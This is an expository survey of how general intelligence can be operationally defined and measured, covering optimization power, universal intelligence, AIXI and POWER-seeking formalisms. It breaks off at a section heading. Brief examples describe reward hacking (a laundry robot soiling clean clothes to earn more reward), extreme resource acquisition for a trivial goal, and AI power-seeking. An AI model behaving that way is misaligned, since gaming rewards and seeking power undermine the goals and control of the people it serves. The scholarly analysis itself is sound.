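# Operational definitions of general intelligence, from power and adaptability to meta-level functioning

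## What an operational definition of intelligence has to do

General intelligence is the capacity to do well at many different kinds of task, rather than just one. Psychologists have tested people for it since the early twentieth century, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want to test machines for it too, although neither group agrees on what it is. An operational definition defines a term by the procedure used to measure it, so researchers can score a person, an animal or a machine without settling what intelligence is in essence.

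Length is an everyday example of a concept defined by how it is measured. Someone lays a ruler along the edge of a table and counts the marks from one end to the other, and the count is the table's length. Two people with opposite theories of space will get the same number. In 1927 the physicist P. W. Bridgman made this a doctrine, writing that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). Taken literally, this goes too far. *Operationism again*, a reply in a dispute about Bridgman's legacy, repeats an objection that L. J. Russell published in 1928, that if a concept is nothing more than the operation, then length by ruler, length by triangulation and length by radar are three separate concepts with the same name.

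The usual solution is to keep the procedure but not claim that it captures the term's whole meaning. One then has to check that different procedures agree. Procedures for measuring length do, and so, largely, do the standard tests of human intelligence, according to Legg and Hutter (2007) in *Universal Intelligence*. Tests of machine intelligence are not guaranteed to agree, and two of them may rank the same two systems in opposite order.

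Demand for an operational definition of intelligence has grown as AI systems have advanced. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) attributes the urgency to systems that outperform people at specialised tasks and to the spread of large language models. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) complains that journalists give AI systems human exams and mislead the public with the results, while people who expect machines to overtake humans cannot say how wide the gap is. The lack of a clear definition can also harm research projects. Wang points out in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that a team may base some design decisions on one idea of intelligence and some on another, and that if the two are incompatible, no technical fix will save the project.

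One can demand too much precision from a definition. In the post *What is Intelligence?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, recalls that nobody ever settled whether "self-driving car" included a car that followed a buried cable, or the Navlab car that drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States in 1995. The vagueness did little harm, but the engineers did have accident rates, speeds and the share of the time that a car ran unassisted. The example is therefore a better argument against waiting for a perfect definition than against measuring performance. MIRI itself goes on to define intelligence by performance that an outsider can measure, whatever produces it.

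### Why IQ does not carry over

Psychology has had an operational definition of intelligence since 1923, when the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. He meant it as a starting point that later observation could extend. IQ tests are hard to apply to machines because an IQ score is a rank among people. The test maker tries the questions on a large sample of people and sets their average at 100 and, in the United States, the standard deviation at 15. A score of 130 therefore means doing better than about 98 people in 100 on those questions, and that is all it would show about a program. Legg and Hutter want an absolute scale instead, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the spread shifts with every advance in technology. The g factor, where g stands for "general", also describes differences among people.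 People who do well on one part of a test tend to do well on the other parts, and Charles Spearman gave the name g to what those abilities have in common. Programs need not show the same correlations. Legg and Hutter imagine a program made of separate algorithms for number series, patterns in shapes and verbal analogies, which could earn a respectable IQ and be next to useless at anything else. Chen also worries that the training data of a current system may overlap with the test.

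A measure for any system needs plainer terms. The agent is the system that acts, the environment is everything it acts on and observes, and the goal is the outcome the agent tries to bring about. The baseline is what would happen without the agent's skill, usually the result of random action. For example, if a rat in a maze meets three forks, with two ways to turn at each and food at one of the eight ends, it would reach the food one time in eight by turning at random. Each halving of the chance counts as one bit, so a rat that always finds the food beats its baseline by three bits. Since nobody can explain the goal to a rat, the tester has to signal it with rewards. Legg and Hutter warn that a low score may then mean either that the animal could not solve the maze or that it never worked out what the task was. The same goes for a program that does not understand instructions.

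### Six short definitions

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains about seventy informal definitions from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. Many of them rely on terms that also need defining. The psychologist Lewis Terman, for example, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, which leaves abstract thinking undefined. Defining it as the capacity for knowledge may also be too broad, since a library could then count as intelligent. On Legg and Hutter's reading, the better definitions share an agent in an environment, some success at a goal, and an ability to adapt when goals and environments change.

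Five of the six definitions below come from that collection. The remaining one, François Chollet's, dates from 2019, and Chen discusses it.

| Who | Intelligence is ... | Part it stresses |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" | breadth |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor and writer | the best use of limited resources, time included, to achieve goals | cost |
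| Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, AI researchers | "the power to rapidly find an adequate solution" in what looks beforehand like an immense search space | how improbable the success is, and how fast it comes |
| Pei Wang, AI researcher | adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | coping with what the system was not prepared for |
| François Chollet, AI researcher | efficiency at acquiring new skills | learning |
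| American Psychological Association, report of 1996 | among other abilities, the ability "to overcome obstacles by taking thought" | obstacles |

Judging intelligence by breadth and judging it by learning can give different answers about who is more intelligent, even in ordinary cases. An adult can reach far more goals today than a young child, but the child may well be better at learning. Legg and Hutter treat this as a question of time scale. An agent that solves a hard problem at once may have met it before, and an agent with unlimited time can try every possible answer, so they look between these extremes, at how quickly an agent adapts to a problem that is new to it.

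Wang thinks the six are not parts of one whole that could be added up later. He compares the main ways of defining AI to views of a mountain that looks like a range from one side and a cliff from another. Each view takes in the whole mountain, but a system built to fit one definition does not automatically fit the others. An accurate simulation of a brain, for example, would not automatically behave like a person, because human behaviour also depends on a human body and past.

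### What Yudkowsky asks of a definition

Choosing among definitions requires a standard that does not come from any of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, set out eight criteria in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. His own definition was "efficient cross-domain optimization", which measures in bits how small a target an agent can hit. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), he argues for several of the criteria by analogy with flight.

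A definition should separate form from function. The Turing test, which a machine passes if judges in a typed conversation cannot tell it from a person, does not do this. It is like the rule that anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly, which is true but does not help anyone build an aeroplane. A definition should also be quantitative, because engineers need to measure how far a design falls short, as with an aircraft that needs more lift. And it should not treat humans as the standard, a mistake Yudkowsky illustrates by imagining the Wright brothers with a "Fly-Q" test normed on the average pigeon.

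A definition of intelligence should also meet two criteria concerning goals. First, it should allow comparisons between agents that want different things. Average utility, where utility is a number for how much an agent wants each outcome, doesn't allow this. Suppose an agent faces two equally likely outcomes that it values at 1 and 2, for an average of 1.5. If we add 3 to both values and then multiply by 5, they become 20 and 25 and the average rises to 22.5, but the new numbers express exactly the same preferences. Second, an observer should be able to infer an agent's goal from what it does, without knowing the goal in advance, and should strongly favour simple goals. Otherwise, the observer could decide that a lottery machine wanted whichever six numbers it drew, and credit it with great skill in getting them.

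Yudkowsky wants a definition that gives credit for creative shortcuts. Strength at chess is easy to measure, but outside the game nothing stops a player from breaking the rules and removing the opponent's queen. He also wants the definition to give a very high score to something that could build a shell of machinery around its sun, and not to give a high score to something that could not build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted one.

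The last criterion is that some test should actually yield the number, and Yudkowsky concedes that his definition does not meet it. He writes that measurability conflicts strongly with allowing creative shortcuts and with comparing agents that have different goals. Whoever writes a test must fix the permitted moves, the goal and the scoring beforehand, but a creative shortcut is a move the test writer did not think of. If the rules stay open, nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone count how many would have been at least as good as the one achieved. Yudkowsky keeps the shortcuts and gives up exact measurement on any real-world problem. He defends this by analogy with probability theory. Nobody can compute a full, correct update of beliefs about the real world either, yet programs that approximate one are useful. This defence is enough for a theorist, but a tester who needs a score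 has to rule out some creative shortcuts.

### Carnap's criteria and a ranking from 2026

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had met a similar problem with the word "probability" around 1950. He held that a proposal to replace a vague everyday concept with a scientific one can be more or less satisfactory, but not strictly right or wrong. He used four criteria to judge such proposals. The new concept should be similar to the ordinary one, but it need not be identical. Zoologists, for example, improved the concept of fish by excluding whales. The new concept should also be exact, and it should be fruitful, meaning that it can be used to form general laws, as temperature can. Simplicity is the least important criterion and serves mainly as a tie-breaker. Defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but the definition is too unlike the ordinary concept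 to be satisfactory.

Wang applied the four criteria to intelligence, and Chen uses them to grade six candidate definitions. To judge fruitfulness, Chen checks whether researchers have the resources to run the test and whether higher scores correlate with better performance outside it.

Chen finds that IQ has served psychology well but excludes animals, infants and anyone else who cannot take the test, and that a machine's score may not reflect what it can do on other tasks. Defining intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems is simple and close to how AI researchers already use benchmarks. However, there is no common standard for which problems count as complex, and even a slime mould can find the shortest path through a maze.

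Reward maximisation also does well on simplicity. But a laundry robot rewarded for washing dirty clothes might soil clean ones to earn more, and a person who plays a puzzle for fun seeks a different reward from a program built to get a high score. Chen also objects that when a child waits and so gets more marshmallows, we cannot know whether the child foresaw the gain or was lucky. This objection is weak, because repeating the trial enough times and comparing the child with a random chooser would rule out luck.

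Definitions of intelligence as adaptation to the environment come closest to a consensus. Chen puts both Legg and Hutter's definition and Wang's in this family. In a 2018 survey of experts by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis, 56% agreed with Wang's definition, the highest share for any of the nine definitions in the survey. Chen rejects the family as too broad, because it would include tardigrades, which survive freezing, and viruses that infect several host species. Chen also objects that these definitions can't be fully tested, because nobody can list every environment.

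Chen again uses the example of children to argue against defining intelligence as learning efficiency. If children learn faster than adults, the definition implies that intelligence declines with age. Learning curves can also cross, so one student may be ahead until both know 90% of the material, and the other may be ahead after that. Chen also objects that the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power, but this is a weak objection to Chollet's measure, which accounts for how much experience a learner uses.

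Prediction fares best of the six definitions because it is simple and anyone can check whether a forecast came true. But two people who foresee rain would count as equally intelligent even if only one takes an umbrella, and a weather-forecasting system that foresaw the rain would count as their equal. Chen therefore proposes a seventh definition, the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the prediction, and ranks it first.

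That ranking calls for some caution, because the paper is a single-author preprint in which Chen rates Chen's own definition without numerical scores. Chen also holds that we still cannot measure the intelligence of today's AI systems under the winning definition. This is hard to reconcile with a high rating for fruitfulness, since testability was half of that criterion. Wang had already noted that the four criteria conflict, so any verdict is a weighted sum whose weights each researcher chooses. A school psychologist placing a hundred children will put testability first and be content with Boring's definition. Someone worried about what a machine might do outside the test has reason to give up a good deal of exactness for Yudkowsky's shortcut.

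## Measuring power by how small a target is hit

Yudkowsky bases his definition of intelligence on optimization power, which he explains in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). An agent has a lot of optimization power if it brings about results that would hardly ever happen without its skill. The calculation doesn't depend on how the agent works, so it applies equally to a person, a program or natural selection.

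There are four steps. First, rank the possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them. This is the preference ordering, and it may contain ties. Second, give each outcome the probability it would have under the baseline. Third, add up the probabilities of all the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved. Last, take the base-2 logarithm of that share and put a minus sign in front:

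optimization power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a tenant is choosing among 1,024 flats, and the baseline is to pick one at random. The best flat has a share of 1/1,024, which is 10 bits. Eight flats are at least as good as the eighth best, so its share is 8/1,024, or 1/128, and choosing it scores 7 bits. A tenant who likes the top eight equally also scores 7 bits for any of them, because ties count as "at least as good". The 512th flat scores 1 bit and the worst scores 0. A tenant who picks at random will average about 1.4 bits, so scoring one or two bits once is no sign of skill.

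The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when the odds are very small. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random, for example, would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also lets the scores for independent successes be added. An agent that hits a one-in-four target (2 bits) and an unrelated one-in-eight target (3 bits) has hit a one-in-32 target (5 bits). A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the total can therefore grow without any gain in ability. A machine that always solves a puzzle with eight equally likely positions has 3 bits after the first puzzle and 6 after the second, although it is no better at puzzles. The reader suggested calling the running total the pressure the machine has exerted, and using the expected score per attempt as its power.

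*A Predictive Theory of Games* describes a similar measure, in which a player is smarter when a smaller fraction of alternative strategies would have done better. It also requires only a ranking.

The lottery machine showed the problem with letting an observer choose the goal, and therefore the ranking, after seeing the outcome. Yudkowsky guards against this by counting the length of the goal's description. Any sequence of thirty coin flips would earn 30 bits if a mind had wanted exactly that sequence, but stating the goal means writing out the sequence, which also takes 30 bits, so the observer gains nothing by assuming a mind. Assuming one helps only when the observer can predict much of what happens from a short statement of what the agent wants.

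Even with the goal settled, a high score is weaker evidence of an optimizer than it seems. Another reader compared the measure to the p-value, which also adds up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as extreme as the actual result. If any optimizer worth considering would reach 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

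### Choosing the baseline

A baseline is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and different claims can give the same success very different scores. In an example from the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several ways of measuring optimization, a robot's owner puts the chance that a room will be tidy without the robot at 1 in 2,048. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits. If the owner has a flatmate who tidies up half the time, the robot scores only 1 bit for the same result.

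Treating all outcomes as equally likely avoids such guesses, but then the score depends on how many outcomes one lists. A program whose goal is to print the smallest whole number it can will print 0. It scores 33 bits if the printer has room for ten digits and 66 bits if it has room for twenty, even though the decision is the same and trivial. One commenter imagines padding the list with a huge number of ways in which the laws of physics might break. An agent that merely wants the laws to hold then gets an enormous score when they do.

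Using one's real expectations as the baseline doesn't work either. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through ten junctions with three exits each, and only one of the 59,049 routes gets there. Against a baseline of random turns, arriving scores nearly 16 bits. But you expected to arrive because your friend knows the way, so against your real expectations the drive scores almost zero. To get the 16 bits, the baseline has to leave out your friend's skill but keep the car and the streets, and nobody has a general rule for doing this. A commenter on the 2023 post makes a similar point about tacos, which are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. A baseline fitted to each place would reflect that difference, but the commenter thinks working out what is likely in each place is the whole problem.

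One proposed answer is to run a controlled experiment that starts with the same messy room, once with the robot and once without it. This works well for small scores, but at 11 bits a tidy room would appear only about once in 2,000 runs without the robot, and at 40 bits about once in a trillion. Large scores therefore always depend on someone's model of what would have happened without the robot.

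People also tend to measure from a baseline of what takes them some effort, rather than from random noise. Yudkowsky observes that a solution obvious to a human doesn't feel improbable, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would never find it. He thinks this is one reason people in 2008 could say that AI had made no progress at all, when the programs had risen a long way above noise but were still below the human baseline.

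### A string of ten million identical bits

A reader called Toby put two tasks to Yudkowsky under the original post, and again under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. In the first, a program must output ten million bits with no two neighbouring bits different. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, out of 2 to the power of ten million, so the score is 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the ten million bits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Many more strings qualify, so the score is lower, though a target a million times larger reduces it by only about 20 bits. Yet the second task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve.

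Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because Toby can see a short program that solves it and didn't notice any effort in finding it. A mind that could only submit random strings to a black box and learn whether each one passed would have more trouble finding the identical bits than the song. On this view, how easy a task is depends on how quickly a searcher finds an algorithm for it.

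He is right about black boxes, but few real problems are like that. Another reader pointed out that if the box graded each string by how close it came, the identical bits would again be far easier to find than the song. Toby also asked about a travelling-salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. If only two of the ten-million-bit strings encoded an acceptable answer, the score would again be 9,999,999 bits, though the difficulty would be very different. The bits measure how rare good outcomes are, but how hard they are to find also depends on the structure of the search space around them. Yudkowsky largely accepts this, and says a measure of what impresses humans must combine optimization power with facts about how humans narrow a search.

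A very capable agent can also get a low score if its goal is easy. One commenter imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads the next time someone flips it. The AI can score at most about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a shell of machinery around the sun to keep checking that the coin is gone. Yudkowsky's measure therefore fails his own criterion about such shells.

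### Counting how much better an outcome is

Optimization power depends only on the order of the outcomes, so it ignores how much better one is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 for the agent. An action that guarantees the 3 hits a target of two outcomes in three, which scores 0.585 bits. Another action gives an even chance of the 0 or the 4. The 0 scores zero bits and the 4 scores 1.585, for an average of 0.792. The second action therefore scores higher, although its expected utility is 2 and the first action's is 3.

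*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by using utilities. It measures the share of the baseline's expected utility, counted upwards from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For the 4 that share is 4/7, which gives a score of 0.81 bits. But a sure 3 now scores zero, because all of the baseline's expected utility above the worst outcome comes from the 3 and the 4. The score also depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome has probability zero. Adding such an outcome worth minus a million raises the score for the 4 to 1.58 bits.

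The same writers returned to the problem in August 2023 with six requirements for a measure of optimization.

| Requirement | Does Yudkowsky's measure meet it? |
|---|---|
| Tiny changes in probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly | No. If the middle outcome goes from 3.999 to 4, the top outcome drops from 1.585 bits to 0.585 |
| Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number changes nothing | Yes, since the ranking stays the same |
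| Adding the same number to all utilities changes nothing | Yes, for the same reason |
| An action with the same expected utility as the baseline scores zero | No. Choosing at random among the three outcomes averages 0.723 bits |
| An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score | No, as the coin flip between 0 and 4 shows |
| Picking between two actions by chance scores the average of their scores, weighted by the chances | Yes |

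Together, these requirements leave only expected utility on a different scale, though each sounds harmless by itself. The last one implies that each outcome has a score and that an action's score is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. The fifth implies that ranking actions by average score gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. By a standard theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two sets of outcome scores whose averages rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The outcome scores are therefore the original utilities with a new zero and unit, and the fourth requirement puts the zero at the baseline's average, which is 7/3 in the example. If the unit is the gap between the best and worst outcomes, the sure 3 scores 1/6 and the coin flip scores −1/12, which is the right order but the same one that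 expected utility gives.

The result has a loophole, because the unit may depend subtly on the baseline and the utilities. The writers call it only moderately strong evidence that any measure meeting all six requirements will be uninteresting. One can also reject a requirement. A reader objected to the fifth with the case of someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, it scores higher under the fifth requirement, although the robbery may well be harder to pull off.

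Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, suggested a measure that meets the first five requirements but drops the last. It is based on disturbance, which is how far an action moves the probabilities of outcomes from the baseline, regardless of anyone's preferences. Garrabrant measures disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of the baseline probability times the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the baseline probability to the new one. An action's score is the least disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility.

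In the example, shifting the chances of 0, 3 and 4 from a third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 gives an expected utility of 3, matching the sure 3, with a disturbance of 0.138 bits. Guaranteeing the 3 changes the probabilities much more than that, but the extra change earns no credit. An action that makes things worse gets a negative score, equal in size to the least disturbance needed to get back to the baseline's expected utility. The coin flip therefore scores −0.020 bits, so the sure 3 now scores higher.

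Garrabrant's measure can't distinguish between agents that guarantee their best outcome, because it gives them all an infinite score. Only a distribution that makes the best outcome certain does as well as such an agent, and its divergence from the baseline is infinite because it gives probability zero to outcomes the baseline allowed. Someone who can always make a coin land heads therefore scores infinity, and so does someone who can always open a safe with a million combinations. Yudkowsky's measure gives the first person 1 bit and the second about 20. It is better for comparing agents that reliably get what they want, while Garrabrant's is better for comparing gambles.

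### Telling skill from a favourable position

A richer agent scores higher on all of these measures. Hanson commented on the original post that wealth and power "also allow people to achieve apriori unlikely goals." Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with bits in any one domain, and that the rest would follow the next day. According to the summary in *SEQ RERUN Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, the next day's post divides optimization power by the resources needed, or by the optimization that had already gone into the agent.

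However, resources are hard to list. In another reader's example, the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. A single fact in his head, rather than status or strength, now lets him bring about things that Einstein can't, but nobody would call him more intelligent than Einstein. The reverse case is a brilliant AI on a computer with sensors and a power supply but no way to affect anything, so it scores zero.

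Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, raises the same objection to definitions like Legg and Hutter's. He writes that such a definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although a country with many people like him could build an empire. A commenter replied that this may not hold for AI, since thousands of near-identical copies with shared goals would form their own collective and wouldn't need anyone else's trust to cooperate.

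The Stalin example fails as an argument against Legg and Hutter. Their definition measures how well an agent does across many environments, and Stalin was powerful in only one of them. His police would not have helped him in a maze or at chess. The argument works much better against optimization power, which scores an agent in the situation it is actually in. One commenter imagines two adjacent buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing them gives vastly different scores.

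To keep the two apart, one needs a way of scoring the position without the agent. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a situation as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and a goal is a function R that assigns a reward to each state. V* is the largest total reward the agent could collect from s under any plan, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and γ lies between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, and E is the average over goals.

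Suppose we draw every state's reward at random between 0 and 1. An agent that is shut down permanently stays in one state, whose reward averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states takes the better one, and the higher of two random draws averages 2/3. If the agent can stay in the first state but can visit the second only every other step, the average falls between these two values, at about 0.59 for a discount factor γ of 0.9.

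A state's measured power depends on which goals are included in the average, much as optimization power depends on the baseline. If the only goal is to be in the shut-down state, that state has the most power. Turner and colleagues address this by comparing two situations under every relabelling of the states. The situation with more options has at least as much power as the other for most of the relabelled sets of goals.

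*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines power without averaging over goals. It equates an agent's power with the set of lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that the agent can bring about. One position is more powerful than another if its set contains everything in the other's set and more. For example, a living agent usually has more power than a dead one, because it can do nothing and get whatever would happen if it were dead, or it can act. An agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to pick the position with the larger set. But most real choices make some outcomes available and rule out others. If one position offers outcomes A and B and another offers B and C, neither set contains the other. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that agents with most goals would pursue can rank every pair of options. Turner's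 measure does rank every pair, but only because someone has chosen the goals to average over.

Both papers belong to a debate about whether AI systems will tend to seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems of Turner and others don't establish a strong enough version of this claim to support fears of an existential catastrophe. The definition can be useful for measuring power whichever side is right, because the dispute is about what agents will do.

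Turner's basic formula assumes an agent that always finds the best plan. This has the odd result that anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win the jackpot, since some choice of numbers wins. Turner and colleagues therefore give a second version, which replaces the best plan with the best one the agent knows. They illustrate it with an environment that has five final states, two of which are almost impossible to find by trial and error. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing averages 1/2. An agent that can reach the three easy states averages 3/4, the expected highest of three random rewards, and one that can reach all five averages 5/6. All three agents start in the same place with the same options, so their averages differ only because of what they know how to do.

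## Measuring generality across tasks and environments

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its optimization power at chess was enormous, because random moves would almost never beat such a player. But Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. A score based on chess alone can't reflect that difference, so a measure of general intelligence has to cover many tasks. Its designers must decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts.

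### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter include every task that a computer could set, and give simpler tasks more weight. They call the resulting score universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E

The agent π is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could be a program or a person pressing keys. An environment μ is a rule that uses the same history to give the probabilities of the next observation and reward.

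E contains every computable environment (one that a program can simulate) whose total reward never exceeds 1. These environments can involve chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss without predicting the result. Limiting the total reward keeps it finite. Discounting later rewards would also do this, but then someone would have to choose how far ahead the agent should look.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent repeatedly guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. To keep the total within 1, a correct guess can earn 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so V is 0.5, while always guessing two heads gives 0.25. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, guessing one head gives only 0.18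 and guessing two gives 0.81. An agent that keeps count of the heads can do reasonably well with either pair of coins, but it has to notice the bias within a round or two because the rewards shrink so fast.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a random string of the same length almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The programs run on a particular computer that the tester has to choose, called the reference machine.

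Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter halve the weight for every extra bit of complexity. This rewards agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also reward this preference. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

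An environment can be complex without being difficult. It may have an intricate structure and still give the full reward whatever the agent does. Its complexity then earns it a tiny weight, even though no environment could be easier.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that gets the full reward in the first environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.125. An agent that gets the full reward in the other two and nothing in the first scores only 0.032, even though it has mastered twice as many environments.

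Deep Blue would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, because describing the rules of chess takes a fairly long program and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score below an agent that only keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. That agent would score below one whose table also includes its own recent actions. For example, if an environment rewards the agent only for doing something different from last time, the simpler table can't capture the pattern.

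AIXI, which Hutter had already described, gets the highest possible score. It is a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

### The choice of reference machine

A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so complexity depends on the reference machine. If a different machine swaps the complexities of the first and third environments in the example, the ranking of the two agents reverses, although neither agent has changed. The agent that masters only the first environment now scores 0.001, and the agent that masters the other two scores 0.156.

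Any universal machine can run another's programs if it first loads a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to any complexity. This bound is good enough for prediction. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, a predictor that favours simple patterns makes only a fixed number of extra errors if the machine changes, and these hardly matter over a long sequence. But in the formula for universal intelligence, complexity is in the exponent, so the swap divided the first environment's weight by 128 even though it added only 7 bits. An agent that acts may also be unable to recover from an early error, because one wrong action can eliminate all later reward.

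In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how badly the choice of reference machine can affect AIXI. They start with any policy, or fixed rule for acting, that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing. They then describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once it departs from it. On a suitable reference machine, this environment gets nearly all the weight. If AIXI uses that machine, it will follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, because departing would risk all its future reward. It also never learns whether departing would really end its reward, since the only way to find out is to depart. Leike and Hutter call these starting assumptions a dogmatic prior.

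If the policy is bad enough, this version of AIXI will score close to the minimum on an ordinary machine. One can also leave AIXI as it is and change the reference machine used to measure it. Suppose this machine gives 99% of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to the full reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also prove that for every computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes.

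In 2007 Legg and Hutter expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter's later result does not refute this, because it relies on contrived machines that they consider unnatural. However, nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to identify one by how easily machines can simulate each other, but the calculation has no solution.

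Another proposal is to accept only machines that need short translators to and from a standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that someone would still have to choose the standard. Judging by their figures, the rule might not exclude dogmatic machines. If AIXI is to depart from the dogmatic machine's policy only when it expects less than 1/1,024 of the maximum reward, that machine needs only 10 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to contain the policy, but a policy of doing nothing takes only a very short program.

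### An approximation that runs on a computer

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate the score exactly. To be sure that a program is the shortest for an environment, we would have to know what every shorter program does. Some run forever, and no general method can identify which.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test, and compare intelligence to randomness. A sequence is random if it has no pattern, which nobody can check completely. But if we defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passes all of them. Similarly, if we defined intelligence as passing IQ tests, the imagined program that can only answer IQ questions could count as intelligent. They conclude that we should keep the strict definition and look for better tests.

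In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the definition into a test that avoids calculating complexity. They create environments by generating random symbols until they have a complete program. Every extra bit halves the chance of producing a particular program, so short programs come up more often and no further weighting is necessary. An agent's score is its average total reward over the sampled programs. Avoiding the complexity calculation saves a great deal of computation. For the C-Test, an earlier test made of letter sequences, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program meant running more than 2 trillion programs.

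The environments are programs in BF, a language with eight instructions. Legg and Veness added a ninth that produces a random symbol. At each turn the program reads the agent's actions and prints a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness discard programs that take more than 1,000 computing steps in a turn, which removes about one in ten. They run each remaining program twice, reversing the sign of every reward the second time, so that an agent that acts at random averages zero.

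They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In episodes of 100,000 turns the ranking, from lowest to highest, was:

| Agent | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Random | at random; its score is zero |
| Freq | usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | learns how much each action is worth after each observation |
| Q(λ) | also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions |
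| HLQ(λ) | also adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter episodes all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complex model takes longer to learn. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per turn consistently raised its score. Letting it use more history seemed to stop helping beyond eight steps, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

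The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or swapped the order of reward and observation. But these are small changes to one language, BF, so they are little evidence of how the results would change with a very different reference machine. Legg and Veness call the test a single data point, though they find it somewhat reassuring that BF was the first and only reference machine they tried.

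*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity below 100 bits, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. But environments below this limit can still be far from trivial. In Legg and Veness's BF sample, just under 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and many environments of 30 symbols, which is roughly 100 bits, looked incomprehensible to them.

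### No free lunch, and whose problems count

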